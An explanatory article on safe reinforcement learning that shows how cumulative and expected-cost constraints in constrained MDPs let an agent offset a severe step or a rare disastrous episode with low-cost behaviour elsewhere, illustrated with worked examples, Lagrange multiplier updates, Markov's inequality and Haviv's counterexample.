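# How constraints on cumulative cost let an agent offset a severe violation with good behaviour elsewhere

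## What is a constraint on cumulative cost, and where can good behaviour offset bad?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in some environment (a video game, a simulated robot, a real road) and after each action receives a reward, a number that scores how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring in the most reward in the long run. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some kind of harm within limits. Researchers usually limit the total harm the agent causes on average, so an agent can do something very bad once and still stay within the limit if it behaves well enough the rest of the time.

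*Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2024) describes an agent acting in discrete time steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, gives the probability of each action in every state. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a single car journey.

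A designer can express a safety requirement as a penalty in the reward, but then has to guess how large the penalty should be. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for safe agents, came with the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the pay is high enough relative to the fine, the car earns more by driving recklessly. OpenAI's alternative was to choose an acceptable collision rate first, then adjust the fine during training until the car meets it. To do this, the designer has to measure harm separately from reward. Cost is the number that scores the harm done at one step, and the budget, written d, is the most total cost the designer allows in an episode.

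A limit on the total is the right constraint for some quantities. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez mention an electric car that must use less energy than its battery holds before it reaches a charging station. The car can use the energy evenly or in bursts, because only the total affects whether it arrives. It isn't obvious that only the total matters for injuries, but the standard formulation treats them the same way.

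### The standard problem

The formal model is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. A Markov decision process is the mathematical version of the picture above, with the added assumption that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds costs and a budget. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a paper that introduced a well-known training method, define it much as follows. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and the cost at step t. The task is to find the policy that

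maximises E[Σ γ^t r_t], subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d.

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A cost at step t is multiplied by γ^t, so later violations count less than earlier ones unless γ equals 1. The sum Σ runs over all the steps of an episode, and the expectation E averages over all the episodes the policy could produce, accounting for randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. Every policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible, and the best feasible policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and budget.

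The usual reference for the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and the book has little to do with injuries. One chapter deals with a queue at a single server, where a fast minute can often make up for a slow one. In 2019, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, called the CMDP the de facto standard for deciding which policies count as safe. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the most common framework for safe reinforcement learning, and *SGPC* (November 2026), a paper on a new training method, starts from the same model.

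Constraints on cumulative cost became standard because cost, like reward, arrives step by step and adds up over an episode. Reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a fixed penalty per unit of cost (a Lagrange multiplier), is therefore another reward, so existing theory and algorithms carry over. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives this as the reason for the formulation's popularity.

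The CMDP framework does not require this type of constraint. Wachi and colleagues also review limits on the cost of each step and almost-sure constraints, which require the budget to hold with probability one. Ray and colleagues also mention chance constraints, which cap the probability of a breach, and constraints on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages over only the worst outcomes.

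### Where the averaging happens

The standard constraint averages cost in two ways. The sum over steps acts as an average within an episode. If an episode has 100 steps, a budget of 20 and no discounting, the total stays within budget exactly when the mean cost per step is at most 0.2, so low costs at most steps can make up for a high cost at one. The expectation averages over episodes, so a single episode may cost far more than the budget d as long as enough others cost less.

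A standard identity from CMDP theory makes plain how much detail these averages discard. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, rewrite the expected total cost in terms of the occupancy measure, a record of how often, in expectation, a policy takes each action in each state. Without discounting, the identity reads:

expected total cost = Σ (expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s) × c(s, a),

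where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. Nothing enters except counts and prices. Suppose that a dangerous manoeuvre has a fixed cost. One agent performs it once in every episode. Another performs it ten times in one episode out of ten and never in the other nine. Both perform it once per episode on average, so both have the same expected total cost. The order of events within an episode drops out as well.

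The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) derives the discounted version of this identity and stresses that it is linear in the occupancy measure. For small problems with a known environment, this linearity makes the CMDP a linear program that standard software can solve. The same linearity also discards information about when, and in which episode, the harm occurred.

Judging a whole training run involves a further average, over successive policies. Training revises an agent's policy many times, and the constraint as written applies to one policy at a time, so researchers need some way to combine the results. Ray and colleagues propose the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps taken. In their experiments, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a step costs 1 if the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, and the budget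 is 25 per episode. The average training episode is therefore within budget if the cost rate is at most 25/1,000, or 0.025. Ray and colleagues defend the measure on the ground that equal sums of cost typically mean equal amounts of risk, but they concede that a run whose cost swings violently can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

The theoretical guarantees have the same gap. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024), Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out that the usual bounds for a popular family of training methods concern the plain sum of violations across rounds of learning, in which a very safe policy counts as a negative violation. If the budget is 20 and the policies alternate between expected total costs of 0 and 40, the violations alternate between −20 and +20. They sum to zero over each pair, although every second policy exceeds the budget by 20. This is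 called error cancellation, a term that Müller and colleagues trace to *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni and colleagues, 2020).

### Earned credit and unspent budget

How a good step offsets a bad one depends on whether a cost can be negative, and papers that use the same inequality differ on this. Achiam and colleagues let the cost be any real number, like the reward, and so does *SGPC*. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) requires costs to be non-negative. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps them between zero and a fixed maximum. Wachi and colleagues scale them to lie between 0 and 1, and note in a footnote that their theoretical analysis depends on the sign.

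With signed costs, good behaviour can have a negative cost, which offsets the positive cost of a violation. Over 100 undiscounted steps with a budget of 20, an agent could incur a cost of 119 at one step and −1 at each of the other 99, and the total would be exactly 20. A longer episode, or better behaviour during it, would offset a still worse violation, so the budget sets no fixed limit on how severe a single violation can be.

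When costs are non-negative, a harmless step adds nothing to the cumulative cost but cannot reduce it. It only leaves more of the budget for other steps. This limits how severe any single violation can be. If an undiscounted episode stays within a budget of 20, no step in it can cost more than 20.

The two cases are more alike than they look, though. If we subtract an allowance of 0.2 from the cost of every step in the 100-step episode with non-negative costs, the requirement that the total be at most 20 becomes a requirement that the adjusted costs sum to at most zero. A harmless step now scores −0.2, which is a small, fixed credit. Together, 99 harmless steps earn 19.8, just enough to cover one step that costs 20, since its adjusted cost is 19.8. Offsetting is therefore possible in both cases, and the choice of sign determines how much credit good behaviour can earn within an episode.

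### Three policies with the same expected cost

A small example illustrates the different kinds of offsetting. It uses non-negative costs, which is the stricter case. An episode lasts 100 steps without discounting, and the budget is d = 20. The designer also regards any step that costs more than τ = 1 as a severe violation, but the standard constraint includes only the budget, not this per-step limit.

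Policy A costs 0.2 at every step. Policy B costs 20 at one step and 0 at the rest. Policy C costs 0 in nine episodes out of ten, and in the tenth it costs 200 at one step and 0 at the others. (More exactly, each episode under C has a 10% chance of being the bad one.)

| Policy | Costs | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 at each of 100 steps | 100 × 0.2 = 20 |
| B | 20 at one step, 0 at the other 99 | 20 + 99 × 0 = 20 |
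| C | 0 in 90% of episodes; 200 at one step in 10% | 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20 |

All three policies use exactly the full budget, so the standard constraint allows them all. Each does 200 units of harm over ten typical episodes. A does it in a thousand small incidents, B in ten incidents of 20 units each, and C in a single incident of 200 units.

B satisfies the constraint because costs are summed over steps, so its 99 zero-cost steps leave the whole budget for the remaining one. C satisfies it because the constraint limits the expected total. Its bad episode costs ten times the budget, and since no cost can be negative, nothing else the agent does in that episode could reduce the total. Only the nine clean episodes offset it. Error cancellation requires a changing policy, so it can be seen in the alternation between expected costs of 0 and 40 rather than in A, B and C, which are fixed.

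Tomashevskiy, who works on simulated driving, also observes, in general terms, that a policy may satisfy the budget in expectation and still produce isolated unsafe actions, and that in some settings one unsafe manoeuvre is enough to cause a failure. If harm adds up as battery charge does, a cost of 20 should mean harm a hundred times as bad as a cost of 0.2, in which case A and B are equally bad and there is nothing to fix. But a designer who sets τ = 1 has judged that harm does not add up this way, and the budget does not account for that judgement.

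The solution to a CMDP is the feasible policy with the highest reward, so the agent has reason to prefer whichever of the three earns the most. If B's one severe step is a shortcut that earns slightly more than A's steady small costs, B is a better solution than A. If C's rare disaster comes with a still higher average reward, C is better than both.

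## How can one severe step be offset by the rest of the same episode?

Policy B satisfies the standard constraint by causing no harm at 99 steps and 20 units of harm at the other. Xiong, Du and Huang warned in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) that a policy with a small cumulative violation can still incur a large and dangerous cost at a single step if lower-cost steps offset it. In their account, as with the adjusted costs in the previous section, steps that cost less than an even share of the budget cancel out steps that cost more.

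Some harms don't cancel in this way. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that is holding a glass and may let go only when the glass is on a stable surface. If the robot lets go too early, its earlier care with the glass makes no difference. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) argues that an episode with many small costs and one severe violation is much more dangerous than an episode whose highest cost stays within a limit. On that view, B is worse than A, although both have a total cost of 20.

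Several recent methods therefore check each step separately. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) uses such a check when catching and steadying a tumbling object, so that a hard impact "cannot be amortized against good behavior elsewhere in the episode". In *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026) add up only the amounts by which steps exceed a limit. They contrast this with constraints on cumulative cost, which let a low-cost step offset a high-cost one.

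### Credit and unspent budget

When costs are signed, the credit from careful steps can pay for a violation larger than the budget. If an episode has T steps and each careful step earns a credit of k, a single step may cost as much as

d + (T − 1) × k.

With a budget of 20 and a credit of 0.5 per careful step, a single severe step can have a cost of up to 69.5 in an episode of 100 steps, or 519.5 in an episode of 1,000, if every other step is careful. A designer who lengthens the episodes without changing the budget therefore permits a much worse violation, perhaps without noticing.

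Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for three simulated underwater vehicles with a budget for average thruster power, in watts. Their training method subtracts the budget from the power drawn at each step, so a step below budget has a negative cost. If the budget were 1,000 watts, four steps at 500 watts would offset one step at 3,000. Offsetting power this way suits a battery, but it would be wrong for a fuse or an overheating motor. The paper reports six performance measures, including mean power but not peak power.

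When costs are non-negative, the agent can offset a severe step only with unused budget. B uses all of it on one step, but the agent could instead split it between two steps that cost 10 each, or among as many as nineteen that cost slightly more than 1. All of these steps are severe, because they exceed the per-step limit of τ = 1.

With only a limit on the total cost, the designer would have to lower the budget to 1 to guarantee that no step costs more than 1. Over 100 steps, that allows an average of 0.01 per step, which would rule out policy A even though it never comes near the per-step limit.

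Zhao and colleagues point out that a policy that keeps the expected cost of every step within a limit also keeps the total within a matching budget. Without discounting, that budget is the limit times the number of steps. A policy that meets the budget may still break the per-step limit. With a limit of 0.2 per step and a budget of 20, A meets both and B meets only the budget.

### Why the best policy may include the severe step

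The agent has reason to behave like B if the severe step earns enough reward. Suppose that at step 60 it can take a shortcut, which earns 30 units of reward and costs 20. At each of the other 99 steps, it can commit a small lapse, which earns 1 and costs 1. Declining either one earns nothing and costs nothing. The designer counts a step as severe if it costs more than τ, which is 1 here, so only the shortcut is severe.

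A budget of 20 allows the agent either the shortcut or 20 lapses. The shortcut brings in a reward of 30 and the lapses bring in 20, so the best policy takes the shortcut and commits no lapses at the other 99 steps. Mixing the two doesn't help, because the shortcut yields 1.5 units of reward per unit of cost and a lapse yields only 1.

This result depends on the numbers in the example. If the shortcut earned only 15, it would yield 0.75 per unit of cost, and the best policy would commit 20 lapses instead. The best policy chooses the actions that yield the most reward per unit of cost, so it includes a severe action when that action's advantage to the agent is large relative to the cost the designer assigned it.

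In Wang and colleagues' simulations the incentive mostly runs the other way. The electrical power of a thruster grows roughly as its thrust to the power 1.6, so doubling the thrust about triples the power. One hard push is then more expensive than two moderate ones. The controllers trained under the power budget also gave the smoothest commands in ten of the twelve combinations of vehicle and task, which is what one would expect if bursts are poor value. (Smoothness here measures how much commands change from one step to the next, so it is only an indirect sign of low peaks.)

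Training methods that charge the agent a price of λ per unit of cost can reach the same optimum. At that price the shortcut is worth 30 − 20λ, which is positive as long as λ is below 1.5. A lapse is worth 1 − λ, which is positive as long as λ is below 1. This leaves three possibilities:

| Price λ | What the agent does | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Takes the shortcut and commits all 99 lapses | 119 |
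| Between 1 and 1.5 | Takes the shortcut only | 20 |
| Above 1.5 | Neither | 0 |

With any λ between 1 and 1.5, the shortcut is the only harmful act the agent chooses, and training tends to find a λ in this range. Wang and colleagues use a common rule that, after each batch of experience, raises λ in proportion to any cost above the budget and lowers it in proportion to any shortfall. Suppose the proportion is 0.01, λ starts at 0, and the agent fully adapts to each new λ. At first the agent takes the shortcut and commits every lapse, which exceeds the budget by 99, so λ rises to 0.99. Lapses are still just worthwhile, so the agent exceeds the budget by the same amount and λ rises to 1.98. The agent then does nothing harmful, which leaves it 20 under budget, so λ falls by 0.2 at a time, to 1.78, 1.58 and then 1.38. At 1.38 the shortcut is worthwhile again, the total cost is exactly 20, and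 λ stops changing.

So λ was at one point high enough to deter the shortcut, and the method lowered it because the agent was under budget. This is correct under the CMDP, since leaving budget unused means giving up reward. A designer who dislikes the shortcut cannot express that through λ, because the penalty for 20 units of harm is 20λ whether they occur in one step or over twenty.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, make a similar point about differences between episodes. The update to λ depends only on the gap between the mean total cost and the budget, so two policies with the same mean produce the same update, even if their costs are distributed differently across episodes. The update also doesn't depend on how costs are distributed across the steps within an episode.

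### Discounting makes late violations cheaper

The example so far has no discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a cost at step 60 is multiplied by 0.99^60, or about 0.55, so a budget of 20 permits a single cost of about 36.6 at that step. The effect is far larger late in long episodes. At step 500 the multiplier is about 0.0066, so a cost of 1,000 counts as about 6.6, a third of the budget.

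Discounting also breaks the tie between A and B. Policy A's steady costs have a discounted total of about 12.7. Policy B's total is 20 if the severe step comes at step 0, but only about 10.9 if it comes at step 60. If the severe step comes at about step 46 or later, B looks safer than A.

Discounting usually shrinks the shortcut's reward and cost by the same factor. At γ = 0.99, the reward of 30 counts as about 16.4 and the cost of 20 as about 10.9, so the ratio is still 1.5. But the agent now has about 9 units of discounted budget left for lapses. The ratio changes if reward and cost have different discount factors, as Wachi and colleagues' formulation allows. If the designer discounted only the cost, the shortcut would yield about 2.7 units of reward per unit of cost, and a shortcut later in the episode would yield still more.

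In practice the distortion is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Episodes in Tetteh and Fleming's experiments last up to 1,000 steps. Their training method estimates future costs with γ = 0.99, though they evaluate the finished policy on undiscounted totals. But the method samples states from all its stored experience, early and late, and discounts future costs from each of those states rather than from the start of the episode. However late in the episode a state occurs, a cost ten steps after it is weighted at about 0.90 and a cost 200 steps after it at about 0.13. An agent trained this way should take proper account of a reckless act that does immediate damage, but it will tend to neglect damage that occurs long after the decision that caused it.

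### What experiments have measured

To find out whether trained agents concentrate their harm, we could compare the highest cost at any single step with the total for the episode. Zhao and colleagues define such a maximum and base their training method on it. But experiments on agents trained under a cumulative budget rarely report both numbers, and the closest results are mixed.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues trained an agent to limit cumulative cost, using a price of the kind described above, and measured its peak cost. In CartPole, one of their two tasks, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cost of a step is zero while the cart is within 1 unit of the centre, and equals the cart's distance from the centre when it is farther away. If the episode ends before step 450, because the pole tips too far or the cart runs off, the cost is 10. The agent's peak cost exceeded the limit of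 2.

This shows that a method that constrains cumulative cost can fail to control peak cost. It is weaker evidence that the agent accepted a severe step to gain reward, because it also earned less reward than the agents trained on peak cost. The episode ends if the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, so a peak well above 2 would mostly reflect episodes that ended early because the agent failed at the task. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues plot peak cost and reward but not cumulative cost, so we can't tell whether the agent was within a budget at the time. In their other task, a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, a step has a cost when the torque at any joint exceeds a threshold. Every method in that task, including the one based on cumulative cost, kept the peak within its limit during training.

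Tetteh and Fleming ran one trained policy for 40 episodes on each of several simulated tasks and plotted how cost built up during each episode. In the navigation tasks, where a robot has to get past hazards, the highest-cost episodes accumulated violations over large parts of the run. That looks more like policy A on a larger scale than like policy B, and it counts against the idea that agents typically save their budget for one severe violation. It isn't a direct test, because there was only one policy per task and training applied a fixed penalty weight to the worst quarter of predicted costs instead of enforcing a budget on the mean.

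The scoring would also have hidden most steps that were severe. Tetteh and Fleming use tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments. In the navigation tasks, the cost of a step is the number of types of violation occurring then. In the tasks where a robot runs or walks, a step costs 1 if the robot is above a speed threshold and 0 otherwise, so slightly exceeding the threshold costs as much as doubling it. The budget of 25 limits how many of the 1,000 steps may be too fast, but not how fast the robot may go in those steps. A graph of such costs can reveal a burst of unsafe steps, but not one step that was far worse than the others.

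The reasons to worry about a single severe step are therefore mainly mathematical. The arithmetic shows that the constraint permits such a step, and the shortcut example shows when the best policy includes one. It is still unclear how often trained agents learn such a policy.

### Scoring severe steps more harshly

A designer who wants severity to matter can build it into the cost and even exaggerate it, for example by squaring the cost of each step. Policy A's total then falls from 20 to 4 (100 steps at 0.04 each), while policy B's rises to 400. If the budget stays at 20, A is well within it and B far exceeds it.

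Squaring also changes the shortcut example, where the shortcut now costs 400 and a lapse still costs 1. The shortcut yields only 0.075 units of reward per unit of cost, so the best policy no longer takes it and instead commits 20 lapses, for a reward of 20. The designer probably wanted this result, and it may be good enough for many applications.

Yet the agent can still use the whole budget of 20 on one step. A step with an original cost of about 4.5, more than four times the per-step limit, does this because its squared cost is 20. If the designer raises costs to the fourth power instead of squaring them, the largest original cost that fits the budget falls to about 2.1, and with the tenth power it falls to about 1.35. As the power increases, the budget acts more like a limit on the worst step.

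However, steeper scoring makes small harms count for almost nothing. An agent that incurs an original cost of 0.8 at every step does 80 units of harm in an episode, four times what the original budget allowed. Raised to the tenth power, those costs add up to only about 10.7, which is within the budget of 20. The designer would also need to keep the original budget to limit accumulated harm.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that an agent may still choose a collision with a penalty of −100 if it expects to gain more reward elsewhere, and recommends constraints for things that must not happen. But a positive budget for expected cost has much the same weakness, because it can allow an occasional violation even when a single one costs far more than the budget. The squared cost of the shortcut is 400, twenty times the budget, so the agent can't take it in every episode. It can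 take it in one episode out of twenty, because the expected cost is then 400/20 = 20. This isn't worth doing when the shortcut earns a reward of 30. If it earned 500, the agent would give up its lapses and take the shortcut that often, for an expected reward of 25 instead of 20.

The same thing happens if the designer keeps the original costs and halves the budget to 10. The shortcut costs 20, so the agent takes it in half of its episodes and earns 15 on average, whereas ten lapses per episode would earn only 10. In general, when no cost can be negative, a budget of d allows a step with a larger cost s in up to a fraction d/s of episodes. A higher cost for the step or a smaller budget makes those episodes rarer, but any budget above zero still allows them, and the violation is just as severe when it happens.

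## How can a rare disastrous episode be offset by many good ones?

A budget on expected cost allows very costly episodes, just as it allows very costly steps, if they are rare enough. This is how Policy C stays within the budget of 20 even though its one bad episode in ten costs 200.

The wording of theorems can hide this. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its agent tries during learning is safe. The probability is over the randomness of the learning process, and "safe" means that the policy's expected total cost is at most d. The paper notes that a single episode may still cost more, so C would count as safe.

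### What the expected limit guarantees

When no cost can be negative, the budget does limit how often very costly episodes occur. Suppose that a fraction p of episodes cost at least k times the budget. Those episodes add at least p × k × d to the mean, and the other episodes can't subtract anything. The mean is at most d, so p is at most 1/k. This is Markov's inequality, a basic result of probability theory:

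P(total cost ≥ k × d) ≤ 1/k.

With a budget of 20, at most one episode in ten can cost 200 or more, and at most one in a thousand can cost 20,000 or more. Under policy C, one episode in ten costs 200, which is as often as the budget allows.

The inequality does not usefully limit how often small excesses occur, because for k = 1 its upper bound on the probability is 1. A policy that costs 20.1 in 99% of its episodes and nothing in the rest has a mean cost of about 19.9, so it meets the constraint even though almost every episode is over budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) objects to expected-cost limits because they "can hide frequent individual violations".

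Markov's inequality is more useful when the budget is very small. If an unsafe step costs 1 and any other step costs 0, the total is the number of unsafe steps, and the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of them. Wachi and colleagues describe how researchers use this fact to approximate a limit on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. A budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per episode guarantees that at least 99% of episodes contain none, but the budget of 25 in Ray and colleagues' experiments doesn't guarantee that any episode is free of them.

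Such a small budget can be stricter than the designer intended. If unsafe steps come in bursts of 50, a budget of 0.01 allows a burst in only one episode in 5,000, although the designer would have accepted one in 100.

### Credit weakens the guarantee

With signed costs, the argument behind Markov's inequality fails, because good episodes can now subtract from the mean. Suppose that nine episodes in ten earn a net credit of 1,000. The tenth may then cost 9,200, since

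0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 9,200 = 20.

That is 460 times the budget. If costs could not be negative, an episode this bad could happen at most once in 460 episodes, but here it happens once in ten.

Some of the guarantee survives if there is a limit on how much credit an episode can earn. Call the largest possible net credit M. Adding M to every episode's total makes all the totals non-negative, and Markov's inequality then gives

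P(total cost ≥ x) ≤ (d + M) / (x + M).

For M = 1,000 and x = 9,200, this is exactly 0.1, as in the example. If M is much smaller than the cost of a violation, the bound is almost as tight as it was without credit.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on humanoid and aerial robots, uses a small credit of this kind. It sets a cost of 1 − δ/(T + 1) for an unsafe state and −δ/(T + 1) for a safe one, where T + 1 is the number of states in an episode and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. The expected total must be at most zero. With 100 states and δ = 0.01, each safe state gives a credit of 0.0001, so a clean episode gives 0.01. An episode with one unsafe state has a total cost of 0.99, so it takes 99 clean episodes to offset it. The constraint therefore limits the probability of any unsafe state in an episode to at most 1%. With discounting, the probability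 can exceed δ slightly, but the excess approaches zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

So a constraint that allows negative costs can still be useful, depending on how much credit a clean episode earns compared with the cost of a bad one.

### An optimal policy with unpredictable damage

C's costs were chosen for illustration, but an optimal policy can also spread its harm very unevenly across episodes. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two actions. Going left earns one unit of reward, does one unit of damage and returns the agent to where it was, so it can choose again. Going right ends the episode.

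Suppose the designer limits expected damage to 5. A stationary policy chooses based only on the current state. That state is the same at every choice here, so the policy must go left with the same probability p each time. On average it goes left p/(1 − p) times, which equals 5 when p = 5/6. Only going left earns reward, so the best stationary policy uses the full damage limit and goes left with probability 5/6.

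The number of times it goes left varies a great deal. The chance of going left at least n times is (5/6)^n, which gives the following distribution:

| Damage in the episode | Share of episodes | Most that Markov's inequality would allow |
|---|---|---|
| At least 6 | 33.5% | 83% |
| At least 10 | 16.2% | 50% |
| At least 20 | 2.6% | 25% |
| At least 50 | 0.01% | 10% |

About a third of episodes exceed the limit of 5, and a sixth cause no damage. Episodes that exceed the limit cause 11 units of damage on average and account for nearly three-quarters of the total. Still, very bad episodes are much rarer than Markov's inequality allows, so this policy is far less extreme than C.

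Castellano and colleagues compare the stationary policy with one that goes left exactly five times and then right. Their histograms show that the second policy does 5 units of damage in every episode, while the stationary policy's damage varies widely between episodes. They conclude that a policy that is optimal under a limit on expected damage can perform very poorly on safety in use.

The limit on expected cost only partly explains the spread, however. The counting policy meets the same limit and earns the same average reward, so the two policies are equally good under the CMDP. The spread arises because a stationary policy can't count how often it has gone left. Under standard theory, designers have little reason to look beyond stationary policies, because these policies can match the expected reward and cost of any policy with memory when the limit is on an expected total. But memory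 can still make the damage more predictable. Castellano and colleagues' method lets the agent track how much of its damage allowance is left.

In a variant, going left always earns the reward but does damage only 60% of the time. With the same limit of 5, the best stationary policy goes left with probability 5/5.6, or about 89%. The distribution of damage is the same as before, because the chance that another unit of damage comes before the agent goes right is still 5/6.

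The histograms for this variant show reward. The counting policy now keeps going left until it has done its fifth unit of damage, so it always earns at least 5. Castellano and colleagues describe its rewards as tightly concentrated around 10, though the exact mean is 5/0.6, or about 8.3. When the limit is 5, the stationary policy has the same mean but is less predictable, earning nothing in about 11% of episodes and less than 5 in about 43%.

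### Trained policies with most of their cost in a few episodes

Researchers usually report only the mean cost per episode, which makes a policy like C hard to recognise. Tetteh and Fleming ran finished policies for 100 episodes each, with a budget of 25, and also reported the average cost of the worst ten. Some of the policies that met the budget on average look much like C:

| Task | Training method | Mean cost | Average of worst 10% | Mean reward |
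|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 | −0.1 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 8 | 76 | 0.0 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| Ant | SAC-Lagrangian | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2,909 |

PointPush1 and PointGoal1 are navigation tasks with many hazards, and Ant is a simulated walking robot with a speed limit. CPO is Achiam and colleagues' method, SAC-Lagrangian adjusts a penalty weight λ during training, and OQ-SAC is Tetteh and Fleming's own method. The figures are averages over three training runs.

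OQ-SAC's result on PointPush1 is almost identical to that of policy C, whose cost averages 20 over all episodes and 200 over the worst tenth. If costs are never negative, the average over the worst tenth can't be more than ten times the overall average. OQ-SAC reaches that limit, allowing for rounding, so nearly all of its cost came from the worst tenth of its episodes.

Yet these policies don't show an agent accepting rare disasters in return for high reward. OQ-SAC and SAC-Lagrangian earned essentially nothing on PointPush1. CPO earned 2.9 on PointGoal1, where three other methods earned about 25, but those three exceeded the budget even on average, with mean costs of 47 to 52. OQ-SAC also wasn't trained under a budget on the mean. The results do show that a policy can have very bad episodes while its mean cost stays within budget, though this didn't happen on Ant, where the worst tenth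 of episodes averaged far less than the budget.

The randomness here also has a different source than in the left/right example. Tetteh and Fleming made the policies' actions deterministic for these tests, and each episode had a new layout. The high-cost episodes therefore came from layouts that the policy handled badly, while the layouts it handled well kept the mean cost down.

The constraint applies to the exact expected cost, but researchers have to estimate that from a limited number of episodes, and even 100 may be too few to include a rare disaster. Suppose a policy has a cost of 20,000 in one episode out of a thousand and zero otherwise. Its mean cost is 20, but there is about a 90% chance that 100 test episodes will include no disaster and the policy will look perfectly safe. If the test does include one, the estimated mean will be at least 200.

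### Haviv's objection

An older objection to limits on expected values is that they can conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality. Under this principle, an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process remains optimal from every state it reaches, so there is never a reason to change the plan halfway through. Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that under a limit on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy may violate the principle.

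Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, set out Haviv's example in full. A process starts in state x. Half the time it moves to chain 1, a group of states that it never leaves. Otherwise it moves to state y, where the decision-maker chooses between action a, which leads to chain 2, and action b, which leads to chain 3. The process never leaves those chains either. Each chain has some bad states:

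| Chain | How the process gets there | Reward per step | Share of time in bad states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By chance, from x | $0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Action a at y | $10 | 0.05 |
| 3 | Action b at y | $20 | 0.1 |

The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 0.125. Under action a it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.125, which is just allowed. Under action b it is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15, so choosing b even occasionally would break the limit. Always choosing a is therefore the only permitted policy, and so the optimal one.

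But if the process had started at y, action b, which earns twice as much, would have been allowed because 0.1 is less than 0.125. The decision-maker at y therefore gives up $10 per step to make up for the bad states of chain 1, even though the process can no longer enter chain 1.

A run in this example never ends, and harm is a long-run average. The expectation matters because each run gets stuck in one chain, so long-run averages differ between runs, just as totals can differ between episodes. The difficulty also arises with discounting. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a two-state example in which the optimal policy depends on how likely the process is to start in each state. Without a constraint, a single policy would be optimal from both states.

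### A different limit in each branch

Chong and colleagues reply that a form of Bellman's principle still holds if the limit is allowed to change along the way. They prove, under standard optimality conditions, that the policy that is optimal from x is also optimal from y, but for a problem with a different limit. If the process reaches a branch with probability p, and m is the average cost in the other branches, their result for the new limit can be written as

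limit in the branch = (original limit − (1 − p) × m) / p.

In Haviv's example this is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05. Action a meets this limit and action b does not. In Chong and colleagues' terms, getting to y has used up 0.075 of the original allowance.

Their proof also shows that the Lagrange multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of cost, is the same in every branch. In Haviv's example, the penalty must be at least $200 per visit to a bad state to keep the decision-maker from choosing b. If the process started at y, the original limit wouldn't restrict the choice, and the penalty would be zero.

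The formula can also loosen a limit, as it does for policy C. If 90% of episodes have zero cost, the allowance for each of the remaining 10% is (20 − 0.9 × 0)/0.1 = 200, which equals C's cost in those episodes. If only 1% of episodes were bad, the allowance for each would be 2,000.

Chong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and illustrate it with a lottery. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke to 0.3. Without a win, the person can avoid buying a yacht and keep the share at 0.2. A winner can either save the money or squander it. If the chance of winning is 1 in 100, the limit for a winner is (0.3 − 0.99 × 0.2)/0.01 = 10.2. A share of time can't exceed 1, so the limit doesn't constrain a winner, and the optimal choice is to squander everything. This happens because winning is so unlikely that what a winner does barely affects the average, not because winners are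 richer.

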